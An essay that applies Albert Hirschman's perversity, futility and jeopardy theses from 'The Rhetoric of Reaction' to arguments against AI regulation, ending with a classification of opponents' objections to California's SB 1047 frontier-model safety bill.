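# Hirschman's "The Rhetoric of Reaction" and the arguments over AI regulation

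## Hirschman's three theses and what they were meant to show

*The Rhetoric of Reaction* is a 1991 book by the economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) about the arguments people make against reform. Hirschman studied two centuries of political debate in Europe and the United States and found that opponents of reform kept raising three objections. They argued that a reform would make the problem worse (perversity), leave it unchanged (futility), or endanger something valuable that society had already achieved (jeopardy). Legal scholars have since applied the three labels to fights over civil rights, gun control and climate policy, and the same kinds of objections now come up when legislators propose to regulate artificial intelligence.

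Putting an argument under one of these labels doesn't show whether it is right. Hirschman knew this, but he also hoped that labeling arguments would make readers more suspicious of them. It is harder to say how much suspicion the labels justify.

### Marshall's stages and the welfare debate

Meldolesi (2020), in *¡Finalmente, un manifiesto!*, traces *The Rhetoric of Reaction* to 1985, soon after Ronald Reagan's re-election, when the Ford Foundation convened a group of citizens, including Hirschman, to prepare a statement on what people were calling the crisis of the welfare state. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf opened the discussion by recalling a 1949 lecture in which another sociologist, T. H. Marshall, had described the growth of citizenship in the West in three stages, each taking about a century. The eighteenth century brought civil rights such as free speech and equal justice. The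 nineteenth brought political rights, as the vote reached larger groups. The twentieth added social rights, meaning a minimum of education, health and economic security.

Dahrendorf thought that Marshall had been too optimistic about the social stage. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that previewed the book, went further and suggested that every stage had provoked a counterattack. Opponents of the French Revolution rejected the Declaration of the Rights of Man along with everything else the revolutionaries did. From about the 1870s until after the First World War, novelists, philosophers and the new social scientists scorned the masses and majority rule. In the 1980s, critics in the United States and elsewhere were trying to roll back the welfare state.

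Hirschman disliked that last campaign and later recalled drafting most of the book in a "combative mood". But he wanted to isolate types of argument, not to explain conservatism or retell the history. He started from the observation that opponents of a popular reform seldom attack its goal. If most people think the poor should be less poor, a politician gains little by disagreeing. It is safer to endorse the goal and criticize the means, and the three theses are ways of doing that.

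### What each thesis claims

The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the problem it targets. Hirschman insisted that a critic making this claim must say society will move in the opposite direction from the one intended, not merely that the policy will fall short or have unpleasant side effects. His founding example is Edmund Burke, who predicted in 1790, before the Terror and well before Napoleon, that the French pursuit of liberty would end in an "ignoble oligarchy". For the welfare state, he quoted Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984), which complained that Americans had tried to provide more for the poor and "produced more poor instead". In 1833, an English essayist had said nearly the same of the Poor Laws.

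The futility thesis is that a reform will leave the problem as it is, because it changes only the surface of society and not its deep structure. One of Hirschman's cases is Alexis de Tocqueville's work on the French Revolution, which Tocqueville thought had changed much less than people supposed. Gaetano Mosca, Vilfredo Pareto and Roberto Michels, who criticized universal suffrage as democracy spread, made the argument more bluntly. They argued that elections change the outward form of government while a few people continue to rule the rest.

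The jeopardy thesis holds that a reform, even if desirable in itself, will endanger an earlier, valued achievement. The standard example is Friedrich Hayek's case against the welfare state. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) quotes the passage Hirschman used, in which Hayek warns that a government with exclusive power to provide certain services must use it for the "discretionary coercion of individuals". In Marshall's terms, Hayek's argument is that the social rights of the twentieth century threaten the civil rights of the eighteenth.

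Jeopardy in this strict sense is much narrower than "it costs too much", and Hirschman gave a reason for the restriction. Almost any reform has costs, but weighing them against the benefits usually means comparing unlike things, and listeners can always weigh them differently. A critic who can point to a threatened older reform, still fragile and widely prized, avoids some of that difficulty because both sides of the comparison are then progress of a kind. Later writers have used the term more loosely. Sunstein describes jeopardy as danger to "some other goal or value", with economic growth as an example, and on that reading nearly every complaint about cost counts. The book itself is somewhat loose when it treats slippery-slope arguments as a form of jeopardy, since the feared outcome is often a future evil and the reader has to supply the past achievement.

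Perversity and futility contradict each other, because a law can't both make poverty worse and have no effect on it. In the lecture, Hirschman concluded that different critics generally make the two arguments, but by the time of the book he had noticed that the same person sometimes uses both in a single debate. Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, writes that Hirschman had in mind a sequence in which critics first say that a reform will do nothing, then switch to perversity or jeopardy once it visibly does something.

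Shorten also argues that futility and jeopardy contradict each other, because a reform with no effect cannot endanger anything. That is true only if futility means the reform has no effect at all. A ban on a weapon might leave the murder rate unchanged and still take a liberty away from the people who obey it. Critics can therefore consistently object, and often do, that a reform will fail to achieve its aim and will also take away something we value.

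The distinction between perversity and jeopardy is less clear, because it depends on how one describes the goal. Sunstein points out that the two tend to merge when the goal is described abstractly enough. A calorie label that makes people thinner but sadder has succeeded, with some harm, if the goal was weight loss, but it may have backfired if the goal was welfare.

Even Hirschman's classification of Burke is disputed. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, argued that Burke mainly claimed that the democratic reconstruction of the French state would destroy existing civil rights. On that reading, Burke was making a jeopardy argument against Marshall's political stage, whereas Hirschman read him as making a perversity argument against the civil stage. Dunn's reading seems at least as natural as Hirschman's. To classify an argument, one therefore first has to say what the reform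 was supposed to achieve, and careful readers may disagree about that.

### Who uses them

Hirschman uses "reactionary" to mean someone who opposes a reform that others present as progress. The word describes a position in a debate and does not show that the position is wrong. The three theses are also not exclusive to reactionaries. Hirschman conceded in a footnote to the lecture that groups out of power will use these arguments, especially perversity and futility, against whatever the government is doing, and that progressives will do so when conservatives govern. In the book he extended this to jeopardy but maintained that the arguments are most typical of conservatives.

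Driver (2014), in *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia*, gives evidence for both halves of that statement. Driver, a law professor, found that respectable opponents of the Civil Rights Act of 1964's ban on discrimination in hotels and restaurants, among them Barry Goldwater and Robert Bork, mostly avoided open appeals to race and argued instead from perversity, futility and jeopardy. But Driver found the same three arguments in the work of liberal law professors fifty years later. These scholars argue that celebrated Supreme Court decisions in favour of minorities backfired, changed nothing, or damaged some larger cause. They still support reform, but they think legislatures should carry it out and doubt that courts can.

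While writing, Hirschman realized that reformers also have stock arguments, and he presented these alongside the reactionary ones in a late chapter. He then wanted to call the book *The Rhetoric of Intransigence*, but the publisher objected to the word "intransigence".

Shorten argues that Hirschman's typology describes conservatism, a general wariness of change, rather than reaction. In his account, true reactionaries are preoccupied with history and believe that it has gone wrong, and they typically appeal to indignation, decadence and conspiracy. In a later article, *Why Bad Books Matter* (2020), Shorten adds that a label defined only by what it opposes has no content of its own, and that its meaning changes with whoever uses it. British centrists, for example, call the hard left reactionary for resisting modernisation, while the hard left says the same of factions that obstruct its goals.

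This complaint about the title is fair, but it does little to weaken the three theses as descriptions of how people object to a bill. Shorten's other criticism matters more for that use. Classical rhetoric held that speakers persuade through reasoning, emotion and their own character. Hirschman attended only to reasoning, and he tended to treat it as calculated, as if opponents pick whichever argument will work, when they may simply believe what they say. His scheme also covers only what the speaker predicts, so it misses objections that persuade because the audience is angry or trusts the speaker.

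### What repetition can show

Near the end of the book, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, Hirschman wrote that he had hoped to establish "some presumption" that standard reactionary reasoning is "frequently faulty". His reason was that people invoke the arguments almost routinely, across a wide variety of real situations. He also allowed, as Driver notes, that repeated use of an argument "is no proof" that it is wrong in a given case.

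Even a presumption needs support, and repetition provides less of it than one might think. Repetition counts against an argument only if bad arguments get repeated more readily than good ones. If a doctor tells every patient that the trouble is the liver, one can suspect that some of the diagnoses are wrong without examining anybody, but only because patients generally have different illnesses. Reforms may have more in common than patients do. Many of them change people's incentives, and people respond. Critics who said so about poor relief in 1833 and about welfare in 1984 may have been reciting a formula, or they may have observed the same mechanism.

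Critics soon objected. A reviewer in the conservative magazine Chronicles granted that both sides' theses had some foundation in reality, and said of the silly right-wing predictions Hirschman had collected that the left "has usually managed to live down to them". The historian Jerry Muller titled his review "Albert Hirschman's Rhetoric of Recrimination". In France, the sociologist Raymond Boudon used the title of a 1992 article in *Le Débat* to ask whether rhetoric is reactionary. Hirschman replied in the same issue, calling the intransigent argument an *idée reçue*, or received idea, in his title. He reused part of the reply in *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* (1993). The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild gave a mixed verdict in the title of her 2018 paper, *How History Has Proven Albert Hirschman's Insight to Be Essential but Also Wrong*.

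The *Chronicles* retort is a quip that doesn't rest on a count of outcomes, but Hirschman didn't count outcomes either. He collected arguments, and he said in the lecture that he would not dispute the substance of what Burke or Murray had claimed. A collection of quotations can't establish a failure rate. His leading example is also awkward for him because, in Dunn's words, "in the short term Burke happened to be right".

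Hirschman had better reasons than the argument from repetition for doubting that perverse effects are common. Some unintended consequences are welcome, and some policies have hardly any. People do not blind themselves to collect disability benefits, for example. When side effects do reduce a policy's benefits, they usually don't eliminate them. Seatbelts may make a few drivers careless, but Hirschman thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise. (The economist Sam Peltzman, whose name is attached to this worry, found in 1975 that careless driving cancelled out the gains from car safety rules, which Sunstein notes is futility, not perversity.) Hirschman also argued that policymakers learn, so they have a good chance of noticing and correcting a policy's tendency to backfire. As he said himself, this applies to policies that governments adjust in small steps over many years, so it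 is less reassuring about a first attempt at something new.

Hirschman had examined one case closely for an earlier book. Colombia's Law 200, a land reform of 1936, was supposed to turn tenants into owners, but according to most local accounts it led landlords to evict them instead. After going through the record, Hirschman became convinced that the law had done considerable good. This one case is little evidence of how often reforms backfire, but it does show that a story of perverse effects can become common knowledge without much support.

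Hirschman suspected that vanity makes these objections appealing, since whoever detects a perverse effect gets to look cleverer than the reformers. Sunstein points to desirability bias, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true. Either explanation would support the inference from repetition by giving a reason for weak objections to spread. But reformers are also prone to vanity and wishful thinking, and a person can be right about something they want to be true.

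### Testing the theses

Sunstein's own answer is to check whether these objections are correct rather than argue about their form. Each thesis is a claim about what a measure will do. His evidence comes from nudges, which are interventions such as reminders, labels and default settings that steer people while leaving them free to choose. Of the many nudges researchers have tested, some have massive effects, many have modest ones, some have none, and a few have the opposite of the intended effect. All three theses are therefore sometimes true of nudges, but perversity is rare. This evidence is closer to a failure rate than anything in Hirschman, though it covers only one mild kind of policy.

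A perversity claim can be quite precise. The law professors Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that automatic enrolment in American pension plans has often reduced total saving. More workers join, but some who would have chosen to save more stay at the default contribution, which is only around 3 percent of pay. Researchers can use pension records to check whether the new savings outweigh the lost contributions, and calling the argument reactionary would not help them do so.

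People who call a measure futile usually mean that it does little compared with the size of the problem, not that it does nothing. Sunstein imagines an anti-smoking measure that prevents 1,000 premature deaths a year in the United States, where smoking causes about 480,000. That is only about a fifth of one percent of the deaths. Yet if each life is valued at $10 million, a figure of the kind economists use to judge regulations, the measure is worth about $10 billion a year. Its costs would have to be subtracted before deciding whether it is a good idea, but the example shows that "this will barely dent the problem" can be accurate and still be a poor reason for doing nothing.

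Hirschman moved some way towards this position himself. In an essay for The American Prospect, he admitted that he had written the book partly as a polemic, and he advised reformers to take the three arguments seriously because opponents are good at spotting real dangers. He described a memorandum with a long list of what might go wrong if the government took child support directly out of absent fathers' wages. Fathers might press for abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman commented that being able to imagine such reactions is very little evidence of how often they will occur.

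The three theses can be tested only to a degree, and jeopardy is the hardest to test. Research might show that a welfare programme gives officials more discretion over people's lives, but it cannot settle how much discretion is too much, and Hayek and his opponents would still disagree about that. Researchers can run trials on reminders and pension defaults, but a country passes a major law once, and they cannot observe the same country without it. Sunstein makes this point about the argument from distraction, an objection he adds to Hirschman's list, which holds that a modest reform draws attention away from a better one. The point applies equally to the original three while a law is still a bill, when both critics and defenders can offer a mechanism and some evidence from similar laws elsewhere.

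## The three theses in arguments against AI regulation

Few writers have explicitly applied Hirschman's typology to AI regulation. The clearest case is the entry on *The Rhetoric of Reaction* in the You On AI Encyclopedia, an online reference work. In the entry, the perversity thesis is the warning that slowing AI will push development to places with fewer safeguards. The futility thesis is the claim that AI is unstoppable, and the jeopardy thesis is the claim that restrictions threaten innovation, growth and national competitiveness. The entry names no author, and two of its passages carry signatures containing the word "Opus", the name of one of Anthropic's models, so an AI probably wrote at least part of it. The matches are sensible, but the entry cites nobody who makes these arguments. It also calls the theses "performances of argument" that close off debate, which is a harsher charge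 than Hirschman made.

Among named writers, the critic Evgeny Morozov comes closest to applying Hirschman's theses to AI regulation, though he writes about technology more broadly. In a passage published in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, he attacks "solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as if they had neat technological fixes, and admits that many of his own objections fit Hirschman's three headings. Slee, in a review of Morozov's book, found it surprising that he would adopt a kind of critique Hirschman had described pejoratively. In that debate the technology industry proposes the reforms and its critic uses the "reactionary" arguments, whereas in debates over AI regulation the industry is more often the one using them. People who argue about AI rules rarely mention Hirschman, so assigning their arguments to one thesis or another is a matter of interpretation.

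### Perversity: rules that make AI more dangerous

Some of the most developed perversity arguments come from people who take the dangers of AI seriously. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, consists of short stories about an America that regulates AI heavily. In one, Alice works on a company's safety team and wants to investigate a new model whose capabilities worry her. But the regulator won't approve the model because it has become slightly worse at recognizing people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Congress passed the rules before an important technical advance, and everyone involved knows they are out of date. Alice's manager tells her to work only on the approval or be fired.

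The rules have a perverse effect, rather than just wasting Alice's time, only if the safety work she gives up was worth more than what the rules achieve. The argument has the same form as the one about pension defaults, and it assumes that a company has a fixed amount of safety staff. That assumption is doubtful, because a law that demands safety work gives companies a reason to hire more people to do it. To support the argument, 1a3orn points to the boards that review the ethics of research on people, and to an American environmental law that exempts some oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones. These are reasonable examples of rules drifting from their purpose, though they don't show how often it happens. The stories are meant to illustrate patterns, and 1a3orn doesn't expect all of them to come true.

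In another story, the United States shuts down its AI companies and researchers leave for countries it cannot pressure. AI regains its earlier level within one to four years, but the work now happens where people care less about safety. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* developed a political version of this argument in 2026, just after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction.

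Leicht, who works on international AI policy, addresses readers whose main concern is catastrophe. A pause could help them only if an enforceable treaty bound every country able to build advanced AI, and that would take a long time to negotiate. A domestic ban could come sooner if people worried about jobs, the environment and big technology companies all supported it. Legislators facing an election would then settle for the ban and leave the treaty for later. If only the United States paused, computing power, money and talent would move abroad, outside the reach of democratic governments. Leicht thinks this would give up unusually good conditions, since several private companies now compete at the frontier and democracies control most of the supply chain.

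The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Leicht objects that supply chains would migrate over time and that other countries could pool the chips they already have. That is probably right, but the perversity argument also requires the relocated industry to reach dangerous capabilities about as soon as the American one would have, or to be so much less careful that the extra time doesn't make up for it. Leicht doesn't estimate how soon it would reach them or how much less careful it would be. The political forecast is also rather fragile, because it requires a safety movement strong enough to help push a pause through Congress but too weak to influence what the pause contains.

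Leicht expects the bill to fail, so the damage would come from the campaign for it. Moderate politicians could easily show that their own proposals are not anti-technology by condemning the pause. According to Leicht, centrist Democrats were calling the bill "idiocy" within hours of its introduction. This argument is closer to Sunstein's argument from distraction than to a prediction about what a pause would do. Leicht supports transparency rules, whistleblower protections and outside audits of AI companies, so the disagreement is over which reform to pursue.

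A pause could also backfire without anyone moving abroad. Suppose a government forbids companies to train larger models while chips keep improving, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. After ten years the same money buys sixteen times as much. If the ban then ends all at once, developers can use the whole improvement, and AI may advance too fast for safety researchers to keep up. This is a good argument against a ban that ignores hardware and ends abruptly. It has less force against a halt to building data centers, which restricts how much hardware companies can accumulate, or against a limit that the government raises in steps.

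### Futility: inevitability in the Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building a technology that promotes American values.

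The belief in inevitability is the one relevant to the futility thesis. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

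Leach set out to find beliefs that serve the industry and illustrates them with representative quotations, without counting how often each one came up. The study therefore shows that prominent witnesses and senators spoke of AI as inevitable, but not how common such talk was or whether the senators had got it from the witnesses. (Leach also describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants, which doesn't fit the total of 21.)

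Dally predicted that restrictions wouldn't work, which is futility in Hirschman's sense, whereas Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen at all. Leach takes Blumenthal's doubt as giving up on any law that would slow or meaningfully shape AI, but Blumenthal went on to compare AI to a gold rush with no rules and too few law enforcers, which sounds like a complaint about missing regulation. People who expect a reform to fail may still want it. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) argues that we should certainly try to regulate AI and that the attempt will probably fail.

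The political prediction looks weak as a general claim. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all passed laws governing AI within three years. This shows that governments can legislate on AI, but not that the laws change what developers do. Koonin, in a paper on the Hoover Institution's website, separates how people use AI within a country from other targets of regulation, and considers rules on uses such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis feasible and already under way. Whether governments can stop the spread of AI has little bearing on whether they can regulate a bank's use of an algorithm to turn down loans.

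Dally's argument is strongest for models that developers have already released, since nobody can recall every copy, and much weaker for the next frontier model. Leach replies that people at a small number of companies are choosing to build ever larger systems, which requires enormous amounts of data, energy and equipment. Even Leicht, who opposes a pause, writes that shutting down the supply chain would be costly but "not strictly speaking impossible". A government can therefore stop much of the AI development on its own territory, so the futility argument has to rest on what happens in other countries.

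Leach also accuses the industry of contradicting itself by calling AI inevitable and yet so fragile that regulation might make it stagnate. Both could be true if AI as a whole is unstoppable but the American share of it is easy to lose, which is roughly what people mean when they bring up China.

### Jeopardy: the race with China

In its loosest form, the jeopardy argument is that regulation sacrifices too much. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a writer named McGinnis, who thinks that regulating AI because of existential risk would obstruct progress that brings "extraordinary benefits". On this view, governments should wait until they know more, because the benefits are concrete and the dangers remote. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) summarizes a domestic version, which holds that American states should be stopped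 from passing their own AI laws because a patchwork of rules would be hard to comply with and would slow innovation.

Neither argument quite meets Hirschman's stricter definition, because most of the threatened benefits lie in the future. But the United States already has a lead over China, and politicians who connect that lead with freedom come close to Hayek's warning about the welfare state. Vice President J. D. Vance has said that if America paused, its people might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vance alongside another Republican, Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace" China instead of burdening developers with European-style regulation. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has also warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

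In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the policy that follows from this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that it makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, regulation slows innovation, and going faster without safeguards makes a country more secure, and he rejects all three assumptions.

Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, citing a measured gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson use OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to explain how that can happen. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines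 have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to write down. They also acknowledge that an AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a large one, though they expect diminishing returns.

A short lead could still matter when the technology changes this fast. Rapid copying is also a problem for Abiri, who wants regulation partly to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. If Chinese developers match American capabilities within months, American safeguards alone cannot contain those capabilities for long.

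On innovation, Abiri reports that companies find good governance helpful and that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. Much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This research is a reason to doubt that all regulation is ruinous, but it doesn't show how much harm it would do to make a developer wait several months for permission to train a frontier model.

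Abiri's reply on security seems the most important, because people who make the race argument usually consider the danger of losing but not the danger of winning carelessly. He lists information warfare, biological weapons and, eventually, systems that nobody can control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has at least compared the two dangers. In remarks that Arbel and Tokson quote, he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully share human goals. He could be right, but he would need evidence about both risks.

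China serves in this debate both as the rival that will win if America regulates and as an example of a country that regulates too much. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) criticizes Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI for setting an unattainably high standard that makes chatbots refuse to answer. At the Senate hearings, Leach records, the chief executive of DeepMedia warned senators not to copy China's approach to regulation.

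The gap that Abiri describes closed after the Chinese measures took effect in August 2023. Strict rules evidently did not stop Chinese companies from catching up, which is hard to reconcile with the view that regulation in itself makes a country lose the race. This is weaker evidence about limits on what American companies may train, because China's measures apply to services offered to the public, and a country that is copying the leader may be able to catch up under rules that would slow the leader down.

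### One objection under three theses

Suppose Congress is considering a law requiring companies to pass a safety review before training any model above a certain size. An opponent says, "If we regulate, China will build it anyway."

If the law is supposed to keep such models from existing, this is a futility argument. It resembles one that Sunstein finds in debates over climate change, that it does no good for a single nation to cut its emissions. But each ton of carbon adds a little to the damage, so a partial cut still helps. If one dangerous model anywhere could cause a catastrophe, American restraint only delays the danger. The length of the delay depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American advances. If they mostly follow those advances, slowing the Americans will slow them too, and the word "anyway" is wrong. If they would have got there by themselves, the law delays the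 dangerous model by no more than the American lead.

If the law's purpose is to make AI safer worldwide, the opponent may be making a perversity argument, but only if they also claim that the Chinese model would be more dangerous than the American one. Without that claim, they are arguing only that the law fails to help. They also have to show that the extra danger outweighs any benefit from the delay.

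Finally, the law might be intended to protect Americans from accidents and misuse at home. An opponent could agree that it would do so and still object that the country would lose power to China. This is a jeopardy argument because the opponent grants that the reform works but says it endangers something else.

The classification changes again if supporters say the law is meant to promote "American security". Losing the lead would then defeat the law's own purpose, so the jeopardy argument would become a perversity argument even though the opponent has predicted the same events. Sunstein warns that the two theses can merge in this way when people describe goals abstractly. They merge easily in this debate because both sides say they want security, so it helps to ask the opponent what they expect China to build, how soon, and with what result.

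Different evidence bears on each version:

| Version of the objection | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Futility: the dangerous model will exist regardless | Chinese developers make major advances before American ones do, or without access to American work | Chinese advances regularly follow American releases and slow down when those do |
| Perversity: the world ends up with more dangerous AI | After a country adopts strict rules, researchers and investment move to places where developers test less and misuse is more common | Little moves, or developers in the new places are about as careful |
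| Jeopardy: the country loses power | Reviews delay releases by longer than the lead, and past leads of that length brought lasting military or economic advantages | Reviews add only a few weeks, or rivals soon copied past advances and the advantage disappeared |

If Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, the futility and jeopardy arguments are both much weaker, because regulation that slowed American developers would slow Chinese developers too. If Chinese developers can advance without American work to copy, both arguments are stronger. The perversity argument also depends on how safe each country's models are, which can't be determined from who is ahead.

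## A test on one whole debate: California's SB 1047

Anyone looking for arguments that fit Hirschman's three theses can easily find them. A fairer test is to take a single bill, list a fixed group of opponents' written objections to it, and see how many the theses cover. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), suits this test because its opponents raised many different objections.

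### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to protect such a model against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety protocol before training it. It then required them to test the model, and barred them from releasing it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

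Developers also had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours to the state attorney general, who could sue those who broke the rules. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, summed up most of this as having a policy, telling the state what it is, and following it.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

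### Seventeen objections

The objections come from four documents. In the Los Angeles Times, Simon Last, co-founder of the software company Notion, argued for the bill, and Paul Lekas, who runs public policy for a software industry association, argued against it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, set out its objections and quoted its allies on a web page titled *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The policy analyst Dean Ball reviewed the amended bill in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Governor Newsom (2024) explained his veto to the state senate in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

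The Chamber of Progress page partly criticizes an earlier draft of the bill, warning at length that developers could go to prison for perjury, a penalty that legislators removed before the final vote. The four documents contain about seventeen distinct objections, not counting that warning and other complaints about single clauses. None of the writers mentions Hirschman, and the classification in the table is this report's own interpretation.

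| Type | Number | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Perversity | 2 | The bill would hold back AI that protects people; it would strengthen foreign developers who follow no such rules |
| Futility | 2 | It would miss smaller models that may be just as dangerous; it might not make AI safer |
| Jeopardy | 6 | It would slow innovation; cost California or America its lead; make open-source frontier models impractical; burden startups more than large companies; restrict free speech; open the way to further rules |
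| None of these | 7 | The risk is unproven; the required standards don't exist; the task is federal; the regulator would be inexpert or captured; developers shouldn't answer for what users do; the law should target harmful uses and not large models; legislators want to feel important |

Ten of the seventeen objections fit one of Hirschman's theses. The exact proportion means little, since another reader could split or merge the objections differently, but a good part of the case against the bill falls outside his typology.

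Jeopardy is the largest group, mostly in the loose sense that includes any serious harm. All four documents warn of harm to innovation, for example. Only the free-speech objection closely matches Hirschman's strict definition. Chamber of Progress argued that computer code is speech and that the bill would restrain it before publication, so a new safety law would endanger a civil right that Americans won in the eighteenth century. The argument has the same form as Hayek's case against the welfare state. It looks doubtful as constitutional law, because the precedents on the page concern online communication and video games, not safety rules for software.

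Ball also came fairly close to the strict definition. Open-source developers publish their software for anyone to use and modify, and they have long been able to disclaim liability for what others do with it. Ball called such arrangements "pillars of our modern economy".

The clearest perversity argument is a quotation on the Chamber of Progress page from the AI Alliance, an industry group, which said that the bill would "thwart advancements in safety and security" and that, by chilling innovation, it would contradict its own stated purpose. The second charge is a perversity argument only if innovation was part of the bill's purpose, as its name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, suggests. If the purpose was safety alone, the charge is that the bill sacrifices innovation for safety, which belongs under jeopardy.

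Lekas made two perversity arguments. He said that Californians would lose AI tools that defend them against malicious uses of AI, and that foreign developers free of such rules would gain ground and put Americans' privacy and security at risk. He didn't estimate either effect. Last had a good reply to the related prediction that companies would leave the state. The bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so to avoid the bill a company would have to give up its Californian customers as well as its offices.

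### The false sense of security

Newsom's best-known objection was that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. This resembles a perversity thesis, but it would need two more claims to be one. The first is that people would drop other precautions because they believed the law protected them, as Peltzman thought drivers did in safer cars. The second is that those precautions would have protected people more than the law did.

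Newsom claimed neither. He then said that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so, in which case the law would have left part of the danger in place. This is only a partial futility argument, because the law would still have covered the large models.

Ordinary people do little to protect themselves from frontier models, so it is hard to think of precautions they would have dropped. Legislators, though, might have felt they had dealt with the problem and put off a law on smaller models.

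Newsom's objection had some merit as a complaint about coverage. The bill required a state agency to revise the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation, so a cheap but dangerous model would not have been covered. The natural remedy is a broader law. But Newsom also complained that the bill was too strict, because it held large models to stringent standards even when they performed basic functions.

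### Objections outside the three theses

**The risk is unproven.** Ball's main objection was that nobody had shown the danger to be real. Ball wrote that public policy "should react to known facts" and that warnings from an eminent researcher such as Geoffrey Hinton were some evidence but not nearly enough.

Calling this objection futility would be misleading, even though a law against an imaginary danger achieves nothing. The label would lead a reader to check whether the bill works, when the dispute is about whether the problem exists. Ball accepted that if the danger were real, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to reduce it. Hirschman's scheme probably lacks a place for this objection because of the reforms he studied. Nobody doubted that there were poor people, or that many adults couldn't vote, but SB 1047 was about disasters that hadn't happened yet, so opponents could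 question the problem itself.

Newsom rejected the strong version of this objection. He disagreed with anyone who thought there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, though he wanted any law to rest on better evidence about where AI was heading. Kohler and Klaus (2024) report in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that supporters could point to a warning from the AI company Anthropic that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. They suggest that opponents should say how likely, severe and imminent they think the harms are. That would have helped here, since Ball demanded a high burden of proof without saying what would meet it.

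**The standards don't exist.** Lekas argued that developers could not anticipate and prevent every possible misuse, as the bill would require, especially without accepted standards for measuring the risk. This fits Hirschman's futility thesis if nobody can comply, and his jeopardy thesis if developers stop releasing models. Using either label makes it easy to miss the obvious remedy, which is to develop the standards first or let companies propose their own.

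Lekas also overstated the duty. The bill required "reasonable care", and Kohler and Klaus point out that ordinary negligence law already requires the same of AI developers. Ball argued more carefully that users can trick nearly any model into describing a cyberattack, that the bill counted "precise instructions" for one as a possible route to critical harm, and that only the courts could decide how precise was too precise. The bill did exclude harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which reduced the uncertainty but didn't remove it.

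**The task is federal.** Lekas and Ball both thought the federal government should handle frontier safety. Ball noted that tests for weapons risks can involve classified information, which developers would have had to show to California's attorney general. The bill partly addressed this by making an exception where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Lekas added that no state has the resources for the job, which could count as a futility argument, but that label leaves out the question of who has the right to set rules for a national industry. Newsom disagreed with his allies on this too, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

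**The regulator would be inexpert or captured.** Ball expected the state's new board to hire people with too little expertise and to give in to groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors. An ally quoted by Chamber of Progress instead called the bill a play for "regulatory capture" by large AI companies. The bill reserved seats for specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and barred members from having a financial interest in companies they regulated. But the politicians who appointed members could dismiss them at will, so Ball had reason to worry about political pressure. If the board made AI more dangerous, that would be a perverse effect, but Ball's complaint was that it would govern badly. Fixed terms or a different appointment process might have addressed part of that complaint.

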